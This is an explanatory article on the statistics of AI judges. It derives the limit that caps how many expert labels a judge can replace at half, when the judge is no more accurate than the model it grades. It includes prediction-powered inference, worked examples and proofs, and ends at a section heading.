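# The factor-of-two limit on label savings from AI judges

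## How many expert labels an AI judge can replace

An AI judge is a language model that grades the output of another model. Developers use AI judges to score answers, compare chatbots and check replies for unsafe content, usually because grading by human experts is slow and expensive. AI judges make systematic mistakes, so statisticians have devised methods that combine many AI verdicts with a small number of expert labels. The evaluator uses the labels to estimate the judge's average error, then subtracts it from the judge's result. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved the factor-of-two limit on these methods in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. When the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no unbiased method of this kind can cut the number of expert labels by more than half.

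In *GDPval* (2025), a test of models on work tasks from real occupations, experts compared finished pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them, and each comparison took over an hour on average. An experimental automated grader was faster and cheaper. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early and influential paper, argued for AI judges because human grading is expensive and because most questions put to a chatbot have no reference answer that a simple program could use to mark the replies. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) estimates that an AI judge is orders of magnitude cheaper than a human annotator. If each AI verdict could replace one expert label, evaluation would cost almost nothing.

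### Ground truth, verdicts and the ways they differ

Suppose a model answers questions drawn at random from a large population. A trusted source gives each answer a ground-truth score s, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The judge gives the same answer a verdict s̃ (read "s-tilde"), also 1 or 0. In other evaluations, s = 1 can mean that human raters preferred the model's response to a rival's, or that the response was safe.

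Three numbers describe completely how scores and verdicts fall together:

- the true score b = P(s = 1), the share of answers that the model gets right and the quantity that the evaluation tries to estimate;
- the true-positive rate p = P(s̃ = 1 | s = 1), the share of right answers that the judge calls right;
- the true-negative rate q = P(s̃ = 0 | s = 0), the share of wrong answers that the judge calls wrong.

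The table gives invented counts for 1,000 answers from a model with b = 0.80, graded by a judge with p = 0.90 and q = 0.40.

| | Judge calls it right (s̃ = 1) | Judge calls it wrong (s̃ = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers (s = 1) | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Wrong answers (s = 0) | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Total | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

Agreement, written AG, is the share of answers on which verdict and ground truth coincide:

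AG = bp + (1−b)q.

Here it is (720 + 80)/1,000, or 0.80. Developers who want to show that a judge is trustworthy usually report this figure. Judge bias, JB, is the average verdict minus the true score:

JB = E(s̃ − s) = (1−q)(1−b) − (1−p)b.

The first term is the share of answers that are wrong but that the judge accepts, and the second is the share that are right but that it rejects. In the table they are 0.12 and 0.08, so the bias is +0.04, and the judge gives a score of 84% to a model whose true score is 80%. Collecting more verdicts would not remove this bias, because the judge's average would only get closer to 84%.

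### Why raw verdicts are not enough

An evaluator could subtract a judge's bias if it were known in advance, but the bias changes with the judge and with the kind of answer. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five models as judges and found that style swayed verdicts far more than the order in which the judge saw the two answers. Three of the five favored longer answers, one favored concise ones, and one was close to neutral. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* covered fifteen judges and found a strong preference for length in cheap models and none in the most capable ones. A correction worked out for one judge may therefore be wrong for another. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing pipelines apply no measured correction and either take the verdicts as ground truth or adjust them by rules of thumb, such as polling the judge with several prompts.

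High agreement looks like a safeguard against this, and it is a weak one. Dorner and colleagues showed that a judge whose agreement is r can still have a bias as large as 1−r in either direction. The reason is a matter of counting. Every disagreement is either a wrong answer passed, which pushes the average verdict up, or a right answer failed, which pushes it down. Agreement depends on the sum of the two kinds of error and bias on their difference, so the bias is largest when all the errors are of one kind. (There must be enough answers to err on. The upward extreme requires b ≤ r, and the downward extreme requires 1−b ≤ r.)

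In the earlier example, the model's true score is 80% and the judge agrees with the truth on 80% of answers. A judge that accepts every answer reaches that agreement without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, and it gives the model a score of 100%. A judge that rejects all 200 wrong answers and 200 of the right ones has the same agreement but gives a score of 60%. The judge in the table gives a score between these, 84%.

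On a leaderboard, one model may get the full upward bias and its rival the full downward one, so raw verdicts are certain to put two models in the right order only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1−r). With the 85% agreement between judges and experts that Dorner and colleagues cite for MT-Bench, that gap would be 30 percentage points. Leading models commonly differ by a few points at most, so to guarantee the right order, the judge's agreement with experts would have to exceed 99% for every model on the list.

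That is a worst case, and a bias that is the same for every model would leave the ranking unchanged. Dorner and colleagues also tried an artificial judge that gave the correct label only 60% of the time and a random wrong label otherwise. It preserved the order of the models almost perfectly on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The judge's errors matter for a ranking if they depend on which model it is grading.

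There is a natural situation in which they do. Consider a task with two possible answers, and a judge that grades by answering each question itself and passing any model that gives the same answer. Let every model under test be strictly better than the judge, in the sense that it is right wherever the judge is right, and on some further questions too. On the questions that the judge gets right, all the models match it and all of them pass. On the rest, a model that answers correctly contradicts the judge and fails, while a model that makes the judge's own mistake passes, since with two options there is only one way to be wrong. If the judge's accuracy is a, the average verdict on a model with true score b is therefore

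E(s̃) = a + (1 − b),

which falls as b rises. With a judge of 80% accuracy, models whose true scores are 85%, 90% and 95% receive 95%, 90% and 85%. The ranking is exactly upside down.

The assumption of strict superiority has some empirical support. Dorner and colleagues cite earlier work by Horia Mania and Suvrit Sra, who observed that when one real classifier beats another, it mostly gets the same items right, plus some extra ones. Even so, real rankings do not reverse so cleanly. When Llama-3 70B, which has 79% accuracy on MMLU, supplied the labels used to rank the ten models that led a public leaderboard in July 2024, their order was badly scrambled but not inverted.

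### Measuring the saving in labels

An evaluator can correct for the judge's errors by sending a small random sample of the answers to experts, comparing their labels with the judge's verdicts on those answers, and using the average difference to adjust the verdicts on the rest. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is the best-known estimator of this type. Because the correction comes from a small sample, it adds that sample's noise to the final estimate. The judge's value depends on how much noise the final estimate has compared with one based on the expert labels alone.

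An estimator θ̂ is any rule that computes an estimate of b from the data. It is unbiased if its average over repeated samples equals the true score, E(θ̂) = b, whatever errors the judge makes. Its variance, Var(θ̂), is the average squared distance between the estimate and its mean, which measures how much the estimate would vary if the evaluator drew new samples. Lack of bias protects the ranking of models. If the true scores of any two models differ by at least ε, and each estimate has a bias smaller than ε/2, then the estimated order is correct with high probability once the variance is small enough.

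The yardstick is the plain average of n expert labels, θ̂_GT, which ignores the judge. It is unbiased, and its variance is b(1−b)/n. The sample efficiency factor of a method that also uses the judge is the ratio

τ = Var(θ̂_GT) / Var(θ̂),

with both estimators using the same n expert labels. Because the variance of the plain average shrinks in proportion to 1/n, τ is the factor by which the evaluator would have to multiply the number of labels to get the same precision without the judge. A judge that contributes nothing gives τ = 1. In general the share of labels saved is 1 − 1/τ, which comes to 20% at τ = 1.25 and 90% at τ = 10.

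At τ = 2, a method needs half as many expert labels for the same precision. For a model with a true score of 80%, 400 expert labels give a standard error (the square root of the variance) of two percentage points. With τ = 2, 200 labels are enough. If each label takes an expert an hour, the judge saves 200 of the 400 hours. The factor leaves out the price of the judge's verdicts because it assumes they cost almost nothing.

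### The theorem and its history

If the judge's agreement is at least one half and no higher than the true score of the model it grades (0.5 ≤ AG ≤ b), then τ ≤ 2 for every unbiased estimator that uses a random sample of expert labels and any number of further verdicts. On a task with two possible answers, AG is the judge's own accuracy, so AG ≤ b means that the judge is no better at the task than the model under test. The judge in the table meets the condition, with AG and b both at 0.80, so even an unlimited supply of its verdicts could not save more than half the labels. The proof assumes nothing about the judge except that it produces verdicts, and it applies equally to crowdworkers who stand in for experts.

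Dorner and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen and ETH Zürich posted the first preprint in October 2024. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference, accepted the paper for 2025 as an oral presentation, which the Max Planck Institute announced on 24 April in its *Social Foundations of Computation News* (2025). The conference version, *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2025), adds a somewhat weaker result for judges that give graded verdicts instead of a plain yes or no. A third version, from January 2026, keeps the bound and makes explicit that the samples must be independent draws from one distribution and that the evaluation must be "non-adaptive", meaning that answers can't be chosen for expert labeling based on the judge's verdicts on them.

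The theorem matters most for newly released models, which are the ones people know least about. An evaluator can easily find a strong judge for a weak model, but a new model may be better than every available judge. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) noted in *JudgeBench*, a test of AI judges, that as models improve, their responses become more sophisticated and require stronger judges. Under the theorem's condition, a judge cannot replace nearly all expert labels, so an evaluation that needed thousands of them would still need at least half as many.

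It can be hard to tell whether a given evaluation meets the condition. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, which documents the tests behind a widely used ranking of models, lists GPT-4.1 as the grader for HealthBench, a test of replies to health questions. For one part of a test of office work, it lists Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, all of which have newer successors. So an older judge often grades a newer model. But these judges work from rubrics, lists of specific points that an answer must satisfy, and checking an answer against such a list can be far easier than writing the answer. Dorner and colleagues note that when judging is substantially easier than performing the task, the judge's agreement can exceed the model's true score, and savings of more than half become possible.

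## How judge–label correlation fixes the saving

An evaluator has n answers labeled by experts and N further answers that no expert has graded, all drawn independently at random from one population. An AI judge grades both sets. Let S be the average ground-truth score on the n labeled answers, V the judge's average verdict on those same answers, and W its average verdict on the N unlabeled ones. The verdicts can improve the estimate of the true score b only to the extent that they correlate with the ground truth, as measured by the squared correlation ρ².

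### From PPI to tuned PPI

PPI starts from the cheap average W and corrects it by the judge's error on the labeled sample:

θ̂_PPI = W + (S − V).

On average, W equals b plus the judge bias, and S − V equals the judge bias with its sign reversed. The bias cancels, whatever its size. Because the labeled and unlabeled answers are separate samples, the variances of the two parts add:

Var(θ̂_PPI) = Var(s̃)/N + Var(s − s̃)/n.

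Collecting more verdicts can make the first term as small as the evaluator wants. The second term shrinks only with more labels, and it may not be smaller than Var(s)/n, the variance of the plain average of the labels. If the judge makes many mistakes, the differences s − s̃ can vary more from answer to answer than the ground-truth scores do, and the correction then adds more noise than the verdicts remove.

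Writing the same estimator as S + (W − V) shows how to repair this. The evaluator now starts from the labels and adds the gap between two averages of verdicts. The gap is zero on average, but in any one evaluation it carries a hint. If the judge accepts more answers in the labeled sample than elsewhere, the labeled sample probably contains more right answers than usual, and S is probably a little too high. PPI adds the whole gap. *PPI++* (2023) gives it an adjustable weight λ, which for an average score means

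θ̂_λ = S + λ(W − V).

Setting λ = 1 gives PPI, and λ = 0 gives the labels alone. The estimator is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, since a multiple of something that averages zero still averages zero. Its variance is a quadratic in λ:

Var(θ̂_λ) = Var(s)/n − 2λ Cov(s, s̃)/n + λ² Var(s̃)(1/n + 1/N).

The covariance Cov(s, s̃) is positive when the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight,

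λ* = [N/(N+n)] × Cov(s, s̃)/Var(s̃),

and tuned PPI is the estimator with this weight. Putting λ* back into the quadratic and dividing by Var(s)/n gives the ratio of its variance to that of the plain average:

Var(θ̂_λ*) / Var(θ̂_GT) = 1 − [N/(N+n)] ρ², where ρ² = Cov(s, s̃)² / [Var(s) Var(s̃)].

The sample efficiency factor τ is the inverse of this ratio. Because N/(N+n) is always below 1,

τ ≤ 1/(1 − ρ²),

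however many verdicts the evaluator buys. The share of labels saved, 1 − 1/τ, is [N/(N+n)]ρ², and with unlimited verdicts it is simply ρ². *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which uses the same quantity to plan the size of health studies, describes it as the fraction of the variation in the true outcome that the predictions explain. A judge whose verdicts explain 30% of the variation in the ground-truth scores can therefore save at most 30% of the labels.

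Large savings require a very high correlation. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) pointed out in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* that halving the labeling cost requires a correlation of at least 0.707. Saving 90% requires about 0.95. The sign of the correlation does not matter, so a judge that got every verdict wrong would be as useful as a perfect one. The labeled sample would reveal the pattern, and λ* would be negative.

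### A worked example

When verdicts are yes or no, b, p and q determine every quantity in these formulas. The ground truth has variance b(1−b), the verdicts have variance E(s̃)(1 − E(s̃)), and their covariance is b(1−b)(p + q − 1). The factor p + q − 1 is the rate at which the judge accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones.

Take a model with b = 0.9 and a judge with p = 0.9 and q = 0.8. The evaluator has n = 500 labels and N = 4,500 further verdicts.

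- Agreement: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.89.
- Average verdict: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83.
- Variances: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the ground truth and 0.83 × 0.17 = 0.1411 for the verdicts.
- Covariance: 0.09 × 0.7 = 0.063.
- Squared correlation: 0.063² / (0.09 × 0.1411) ≈ 0.31.
- Best weight: (4,500/5,000) × 0.063/0.1411 ≈ 0.40.

The variance ratio is 1 − 0.9 × 0.3125 ≈ 0.72, so τ is about 1.39 and the 500 labels give the precision of about 696. The standard error falls from 1.34 percentage points to 1.14. This judge agrees with the experts on 89% of answers, and 4,500 of its verdicts add as much precision as about 196 more labels.

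Further verdicts add little:

| Further verdicts (N) | Best weight λ* | Variance ratio | 500 labels act like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 500 |
| 500 | 0.22 | 0.84 | 593 |
| 4,500 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 696 |
| 49,500 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 724 |
| Unlimited | 0.45 | 0.69 | 727 |

The first 500 verdicts are worth 93 labels. The 45,000 verdicts added between the third and fourth rows are worth 28, and all further verdicts together are worth about 3. With unlimited verdicts, τ is about 1.45.

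Untuned PPI does worse here than the labels alone. The judge is wrong on 11% of answers and has a bias of −0.07, so Var(s − s̃) = 0.11 − 0.07² = 0.1051, which is larger than the ground truth's variance of 0.09. With the noise from the 4,500 verdicts included, the standard error is 1.55 percentage points, so the estimate is only as precise as one from about 373 labels alone. Unlimited verdicts would raise that number to about 428, still below the 500 labels actually used.

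Out of 1,000 answers, this judge accepts 830, of which 810 are right, and rejects 170, of which 90 are right. An accepted answer is therefore right with probability π₁ = 810/830 ≈ 0.976, and a rejected one with probability π₀ = 90/170 ≈ 0.529. Moving from a rejection to an acceptance raises the chance that the answer is right by only about 0.45, but untuned PPI counts the difference as a full point. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that for yes-or-no scores the ratio Cov(s, s̃)/Var(s̃) equals π₁ − π₀. The best weight is therefore this difference multiplied by N/(N+n), a factor that accounts for the noise in W.

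A single run illustrates the overcorrection. Suppose that, of the 500 labeled answers, the experts pass 455 and the judge accepts 425, and that the judge accepts 83% of the other 4,500. Then S = 0.91, V = 0.85 and W = 0.83. The labels alone give 0.910. PPI subtracts the full two-point gap between V and W and gives 0.890. Tuned PPI subtracts 0.40 times the gap and gives 0.902.

Untuned PPI (λ = 1) has lower variance than λ = 0 only if λ* is greater than one half, because the variance is a quadratic in λ that reaches its minimum at λ* and returns to its λ = 0 value at 2λ*. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, which covered judges with p and q between 0.6 and 0.8, tuning typically made confidence intervals 35% to 55% narrower than those of untuned PPI.

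### Correlation and agreement

High agreement does not guarantee a large saving either. The three judges described earlier each agree with the ground truth on 80% of the answers from a model with a true score of 80%, but their savings differ. The one that accepts everything saves no labels, because its verdicts never vary. The one with p = 0.90 and q = 0.40 has ρ² ≈ 0.11 and can save at most 11%. The one that rejects all the wrong answers and 200 right ones has ρ² = 0.375 and can save up to 37.5%, despite its much larger bias. PPI needs no extra labels to remove a larger bias. The number of labels it needs depends on how much of the variation in the ground truth the verdicts leave unexplained.

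For any agreement rate from one half up to just short of 1, Dorner and colleagues construct a judge with no bias and no correlation with the expert labels. It accepts a share b of the answers at random, where b is the true score, so its average verdict is exactly the true score. With b = 0.95, it agrees with the experts on 90.5% of answers. An evaluator still gains nothing from this judge, because the evaluator does not know that the bias is zero and has to estimate it from the labeled answers, which in this case is as hard as estimating b directly.

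Evaluators can also use the formula to plan an evaluation before paying for labels. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) sets a target precision, equivalent to between 50 and 500 human reviews, and calculates how many reviews are needed to reach it for a given number of verdicts and a given squared correlation. In the worked example, an evaluator with 5,000 answers in total needs about 355 labels to match the precision of 500 plain labels. If the squared correlation were zero, the evaluator would need all 500.

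*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 as a rule of thumb. Its simulations used pools of 1,000 items with 15 to 200 labels, and measured how many times as many labels an ordinary test would need to detect a difference as reliably as PPI. This multiplier stayed below 1.25 for every type of data when ρ² was near 0.2, and was above 1.25 for all of them when ρ² was near 0.4. These results roughly agree with the formula, which gives ceilings of 1.25 and 1.67. The judge in the worked example, with its 89% agreement, falls below the 0.4 threshold.

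### Why no unbiased estimator does better

The ceiling of 1/(1 − ρ²) applies beyond tuned PPI. Theorem 5 of Dorner and colleagues shows that, for yes-or-no scores, no unbiased estimator of b has lower variance than tuned PPI with the weight λ* when both use n labeled answers with their verdicts and N further verdicts, all independent random draws. The limit of two then follows from a separate bound, which is that ρ² cannot exceed one half when 0.5 ≤ AG ≤ b.

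The proof can cover every estimator because only three numbers are unknown. A ground-truth score and a verdict are each 1 or 0, so there are four possible pairs. The probabilities of these pairs add up to 1, so three numbers, such as b, p and q, are enough to determine all four. Every possible combination of a model and a judge corresponds to some values of b, p and q, so the independent scores and verdicts have no further regularity that a better estimator could exploit.

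The evaluator cannot determine b, p and q from verdicts alone, because any number of verdicts gives an estimate of only one quantity, the acceptance rate bp + (1−b)(1−q). In the worked example, where b = 0.9, p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, that rate is 83%. A much weaker model, with b = 0.5, has the same acceptance rate if p = 0.9 and q = 0.24, so the evaluator needs labels to distinguish the two cases.

The Cramér–Rao bound turns this into a precise limit. It gives a lower bound on the variance of any unbiased estimator, based on the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the probability of the observed data responds to a small change in the unknown. With one unknown, the bound is 1 divided by the information. An expert label carries 1/[b(1−b)] of information about b, so for n labels without a judge the bound is b(1−b)/n, which is the variance of the plain average. With three unknowns, the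 information is a 3 × 3 matrix, and the bound for b is the corresponding entry of the inverse matrix. Inverting the matrix accounts for how uncertainty about p and q makes b harder to estimate.

Dorner and colleagues wrote out the matrix for b, p and q and inverted it with the help of a computer algebra system. A change of unknowns makes the calculation short enough to do by hand. Describe the data by the acceptance rate m = E(s̃) and by the two recalibrated verdicts π₁ and π₀. The true score is then

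b = mπ₁ + (1−m)π₀.

All N + n verdicts carry information about m. Expert labels on accepted answers carry information about π₁, and labels on rejected answers about π₀. None of these sources says anything about the other two unknowns, so the matrix is diagonal and the floor for b is a sum of three separate terms:

(π₁ − π₀)² m(1−m)/(N+n) + mπ₁(1−π₁)/n + (1−m)π₀(1−π₀)/n.

In the first term, (π₁ − π₀)² m(1−m) is the part of the variance of the ground truth that the verdicts explain, which equals ρ²b(1−b). The other two terms together contain the unexplained part, (1−ρ²)b(1−b). The floor is therefore

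b(1−b) × [ρ²/(N+n) + (1−ρ²)/n].

Factoring out 1/n gives b(1−b)/n × (1 − [N/(N+n)]ρ²), which is the variance of tuned PPI. Since this variance equals the floor, tuned PPI is the best estimator these data allow.

In the worked example, the ground truth has a variance of 0.09. The verdicts explain about 0.028 of it, and the evaluator can average that part over all 5,000 answers. The remaining 0.062 is variation that only an expert can see, and the evaluator has just 500 labels to average it over. More verdicts would barely increase the saving, because they reduce only the first part's contribution to the variance of the estimate, and that contribution is already tiny.

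The theorem covers only estimators that are unbiased for every combination of b, p and q. This excludes a rule that always returns 0.9, which would have no variance and would be right in the worked example but wrong for other models. The theorem also treats p and q as unknown. An evaluator who somehow knew them in advance would only have to estimate b, and the floor would be lower.

The evaluator does not know λ*, because it depends on b, p and q, and usually estimates it from the labeled sample. Chaganty and colleagues showed that this introduces a bias of order 1/n, which soon becomes negligible next to a standard error of order 1/√n. Estimating the weight also adds variance, which can matter more. *PPI++* describes its estimator as never worse than classical inference, which holds when the labeled sample is large. *No Free Lunch* (2025) worked out the small-sample case for jointly normal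 labels and predictions. If the two are correlated, the tuned estimator does worse than the labels alone when the number of labels is below some minimum. If they are uncorrelated, it always does worse, because the best weight is zero and the estimated weight is never exactly zero. Evaluations with few labels will therefore tend to fall somewhat short of 1/(1 − ρ²).

The Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from medical screening tests, solves the acceptance-rate equation for b using estimates of p and q from the labeled sample. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it because it can stay unbiased when the labeled answers come from a different population than the rest, though they acknowledge that its variance can be higher than that of the alternatives. The method divides by p + q − 1, which magnifies every error in the estimated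 rates. Under the paper's large-sample formula, the 500 labels in the worked example give only the precision of about 196. Chen and colleagues proved that for large samples, and for any judge that does better than chance, the method is never more precise than even untuned PPI. They also compared the estimators on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other chatbots, using a tenth of the votes as labels. The 90% confidence intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with tuned PPI, 0.35 to 0.44 with plain PPI, and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan–Gladen, which is most of the range from 0 to 1.

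### Older forms of the formula

The variance formula is much older than AI judges. A statistician named Tenenbein derived it in 1970 for a situation with two measuring devices, one accurate and expensive, the other cheap and prone to error. Swensen (1988), in *Estimating Change in a Proportion by Combining Measurements*, restated it for labor statistics at Norway's Central Bureau of Statistics. There the cheap device was the administrative registers, which recorded whether each person belonged to the labor force but were often out of date. The accurate device was a quarterly interview survey. In the notation used here, Tenenbein's variance is

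b(1−b) × [(1−K)/n + K/(N+n)],

where K, the "reliability coefficient", is the squared correlation between the two classifications. With K = ρ² this is the Cramér–Rao floor, term for term. For the worked example it gives 0.09 × (0.6875/500 + 0.3125/5,000), or about 0.00013, the same as the variance of tuned PPI.

Tenenbein's estimator is a useful way to picture what the tuning in PPI does. The evaluator sorts the labeled answers by verdict, computes the share of right answers in each group, and averages the two shares, weighting each by how common its verdict is among all the answers. In the single run described above, suppose 415 of the 425 accepted answers in the labeled sample were right, as were 40 of the 75 rejected ones. The judge accepted 83.2% of all 5,000 answers, so the estimate is 0.832 × 415/425 + 0.168 × 40/75, or 0.902. Tuned PPI gives the same figure if the evaluator estimates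 π₁ − π₀ from the labeled sample, because the two formulas are then algebraically identical. According to Swensen, Tenenbein had also shown that this is the maximum likelihood estimator, which gives the value of b under which the observed data are most probable. Chen and colleagues reached the same equivalence for AI judges, for large samples.

Chaganty and colleagues came to the problem from the evaluation of machine-written text. The cheap judges of the time were metrics such as ROUGE, which scores a text by how much of its wording overlaps with a reference. They used control variates, a general technique for reducing noise by subtracting a correlated quantity with a known average, and arrived at the same estimator for the case where verdicts are free and unlimited. They also allowed for disagreement among the human annotators. With γ as the ratio of annotator noise to real variation in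 quality, their version of τ is

(1 + γ)/(1 − ρ² + γ).

Here ρ is the correlation of the metric with the average human opinion. Without annotator noise, γ is zero and the formula reduces to 1/(1 − ρ²). With noise, even a perfect metric cannot raise the factor above (1 + γ)/γ. For ratings of the overall quality of news summaries, the measured γ was 1.00, which gives a cap of 2. This cap comes from noise in the human labels and does not depend on how good the judge is, so its match with the limit of Dorner and colleagues is a coincidence. When the annotators corrected the summaries instead of rating them, γ fell to 0.36 and the cap rose to about 3.8.

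The 2018 optimality result is weaker than Theorem 5. Chaganty and colleagues proved that no unbiased estimator has a lower worst-case variance across all distributions with a given correlation and given variances. Another estimator could still do better on some of those distributions, perhaps including the one the evaluator faces. Theorem 5 rules this out by proving a lower bound for each combination of b, p and q. This is possible because yes-or-no scores leave only three unknowns, whereas the 2018 theorem also covers metrics and ratings on a continuous scale.

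## The factor-of-two theorem and why it holds

With unlimited verdicts, the share of expert labels that an AI judge can save equals the squared correlation ρ² between verdicts and ground truth. The limit of two therefore depends on how large ρ² can be when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades. Dorner and colleagues settle this in Theorem 6, their main result:

if 0.5 ≤ AG ≤ b, then ρ² ≤ 1/2.

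Corollary 7 combines this result with Theorem 5, which states that tuned PPI is optimal. Under the same condition, τ ≤ 2 for every unbiased estimator that Theorem 5 covers. This holds for any n and N, and for any b, p and q strictly between 0 and 1 that meet the condition.

Under the same condition, the slightly stronger bound τ ≤ 2b also holds, and its proof is shorter. For a model with a true score of 80%, τ is at most 1.6, so the judge can save at most 37.5% of the labels.

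### The published proof

Fix the model's true score b and the judge's agreement AG, and write δ = b − AG for the gap between them. This fixes how many errors the judge makes but not which kind. A strict judge catches most wrong answers and also fails many right ones. A lenient judge does the opposite. Dorner and colleagues solve AG = bp + (1−b)q for p, so that the true-negative rate q alone measures how strict the judge is. The squared correlation becomes

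ρ² = (1−b) [(2b−1)q − δ]² / { b [δ + 2(1−b)q] [1 − δ − 2(1−b)q] }.

The last two brackets are the shares of answers that the judge rejects and accepts.

Next, we find the q that makes this largest. The derivative with respect to q is zero at two points. One is q = δ/(2b−1), where the correlation is zero, so it is a minimum. The other is negative, and a true-negative rate can't be negative. The maximum must therefore be at one end of the range, q = 0 or q = 1.

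At q = 0, the judge accepts every wrong answer, and the formula reduces to

ρ² = δ(1−b) / [b(1−δ)].

Here ρ² never exceeds 1/9, which it reaches at AG = 0.5 and b = 0.75. This case can arise in practice. The earlier judge that reversed the ranking of strictly better models fits it, because it passed all their wrong answers. Dorner and colleagues show separately that τ is at most 1.125 in this situation. If the judge's accuracy is 80% and the model's is 90%, ρ² is about 0.012, so the verdicts would save only about 1% of the labels.

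At q = 1, the judge rejects every wrong answer, and all its errors are right answers that it fails. The formula is then

ρ² = (1−b)(b + AG − 1) / [b(2 − b − AG)].

Dorner and colleagues hold AG fixed and look for the best gap δ. If AG is below 2/3, the best gap is 1 − 3AG/2, and ρ² stays below 1/4. If AG is 2/3 or more, the best gap is zero, which means that b = AG and

ρ² = (2b−1)/(2b).

This rises with b and approaches one half as b approaches 1. Judges can get arbitrarily close to this limit but cannot reach it, because the ground-truth scores of a model with b = 1 would not vary, which would leave nothing to estimate.

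With b = 0.9 and AG = 0.89, as in the worked example, the judge makes 110 errors per 1,000 answers whatever the value of q. But ρ² is 0.001 at q = 0, 0.31 at the example's q of 0.8, and 0.42 at q = 1. For a model that is usually right, a judge of given agreement is most useful when it catches every wrong answer and makes all its errors by failing right ones.

### A shorter proof

The published proof finds the maximum by calculus, which confirms the number one half but doesn't show where it comes from. We can explain it by counting the judge's rejections.

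Agreement adds up the right answers that the judge accepts and the wrong answers that it rejects. The true score adds up the right answers that it accepts and the right answers that it rejects. The accepted right answers appear in both sums, so they cancel:

AG − b = (1−b)q − b(1−p).

The right-hand side is the share of answers that are wrong and rejected, minus the share that are right and rejected. So AG ≤ b holds exactly when at least half of the rejected answers are right. In terms of the recalibrated verdicts, this condition is π₀ ≥ 1/2, where π₀ is the probability that a rejected answer is right.

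The requirement that AG ≥ 0.5 means the judge is correct on at least half of all answers. If it is correct on at most half of its rejections, it must be correct on at least half of its acceptances. So π₁, the probability that an accepted answer is right, is also at least 1/2.

Suppose someone sees only the judge's verdict and has to guess whether the answer is right. "Right" is the better guess after an acceptance and at least as good as "wrong" after a rejection. They can therefore do no better than to ignore the judge and always guess "right". This constant verdict errs on a share 1−b of the answers.

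Even so, the verdict may carry information. If a rejection lowers the chance that an answer is right from 90% to 50%, the best guess stays the same, but the person guessing should be much less confident. Variance registers this change. In a group of answers of which a share π is right, the ground-truth scores have variance π(1−π). Since 1−π is the share of wrong answers in the group, each wrong answer can be thought of as contributing π to the total. Both groups have π ≥ 1/2, so each wrong answer contributes at least one half. Wrong answers make up a share 1−b of the whole, which gives

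mπ₁(1−π₁) + (1−m)π₀(1−π₀) ≥ (1−b)/2,

where m is the share of answers that the judge accepts. (The general form of this step, valid for any π between 0 and 1, is that π(1−π) is at least half of the smaller of π and 1−π. The smaller of the two is the error rate of the best guess.)

The left-hand side is the variance that remains once the verdicts are known. The derivation of the Cramér–Rao floor showed that it equals (1−ρ²)b(1−b). Dividing both sides by b(1−b) gives

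1 − ρ² ≥ 1/(2b),

and therefore

ρ² ≤ 1 − 1/(2b) and τ ≤ 2b.

Because b is below 1, Theorem 6 and Corollary 7 follow at once.

Before the judge gives its verdicts, all the answers form a single group, and each wrong answer contributes b to the variance. After the verdicts split the answers into two groups, each wrong answer still contributes at least 1/2, so the variance can shrink by a factor of at most b/(1/2) = 2b. To reduce it further, the judge would have to gather wrong answers into a group where they outnumber the right ones, but AG ≤ b implies that its rejections are not such a group.

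The sharper bound is implicit in the appendix to Dorner and colleagues' paper. Their Theorem 15, which extends the result to graded verdicts, also allows for judges that make fewer errors than the model. Its proof derives the inequality ρ² ≤ 1 − ε/(2b), where b is the model's true score and ε = 1 covers a judge that does not make fewer errors than the model. The proof then sets b to 1, which makes the right-hand side largest, to get a bound that does not depend on the model. That bound is useful before an evaluation, when b is still unknown, but it is much looser for models of middling quality. With ε = 1, the original inequality limits the share of labels saved to 17% at a true score of 60%, 37.5% at 80%, 44% at 90% and 49.5% at 99%. At 50% the limit is zero, because the condition then forces AG to be exactly 0.5, and with half the answers right, such a judge's verdicts are uncorrelated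 with the truth.

No smaller function of b is a valid upper bound on ρ². For example, one of the judges described earlier rejects all 200 wrong answers and 200 of the 800 right ones, and its ρ² of 0.375 exactly equals the bound, 1 − 1/(2 × 0.8).

### The theorem in the worked example

In the worked example, the judge rejects 170 of every 1,000 answers. Of these, 80 are wrong and 90 are right, so 47% of its rejections are correct. Because that is just under half, agreement (89%) is just below the true score (90%). The one-point difference arises because the judge rejects 10 more right answers than wrong ones.

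The bound allows ρ² up to 0.44 and τ up to 1.8, but the actual values are 0.31 and 1.45. A small part of the shortfall comes from the missing point of agreement, which lowers the highest possible ρ² from 0.44 to 0.42. The rest comes from the 20 wrong answers that the judge accepts. The judge also accepts 810 right answers, so each of these 20 contributes 0.98 to the remaining variance. Each of the 80 wrong answers that the judge rejects contributes only 0.53, close to the minimum of 0.5.

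Evaluators can check whether a judge is above or below the threshold of one half by counting how often the experts confirm its rejections among the labeled answers. In the single run described earlier, the judge rejected 75 of the 500 labeled answers, and the experts confirmed 35 of these rejections, again 47%. With so few rejections, the standard error is about six percentage points, so the true rate could be on either side of one half. This matters little near the threshold, because the ceiling on label savings rises gradually as the judge improves.

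### Why high agreement does not escape the limit

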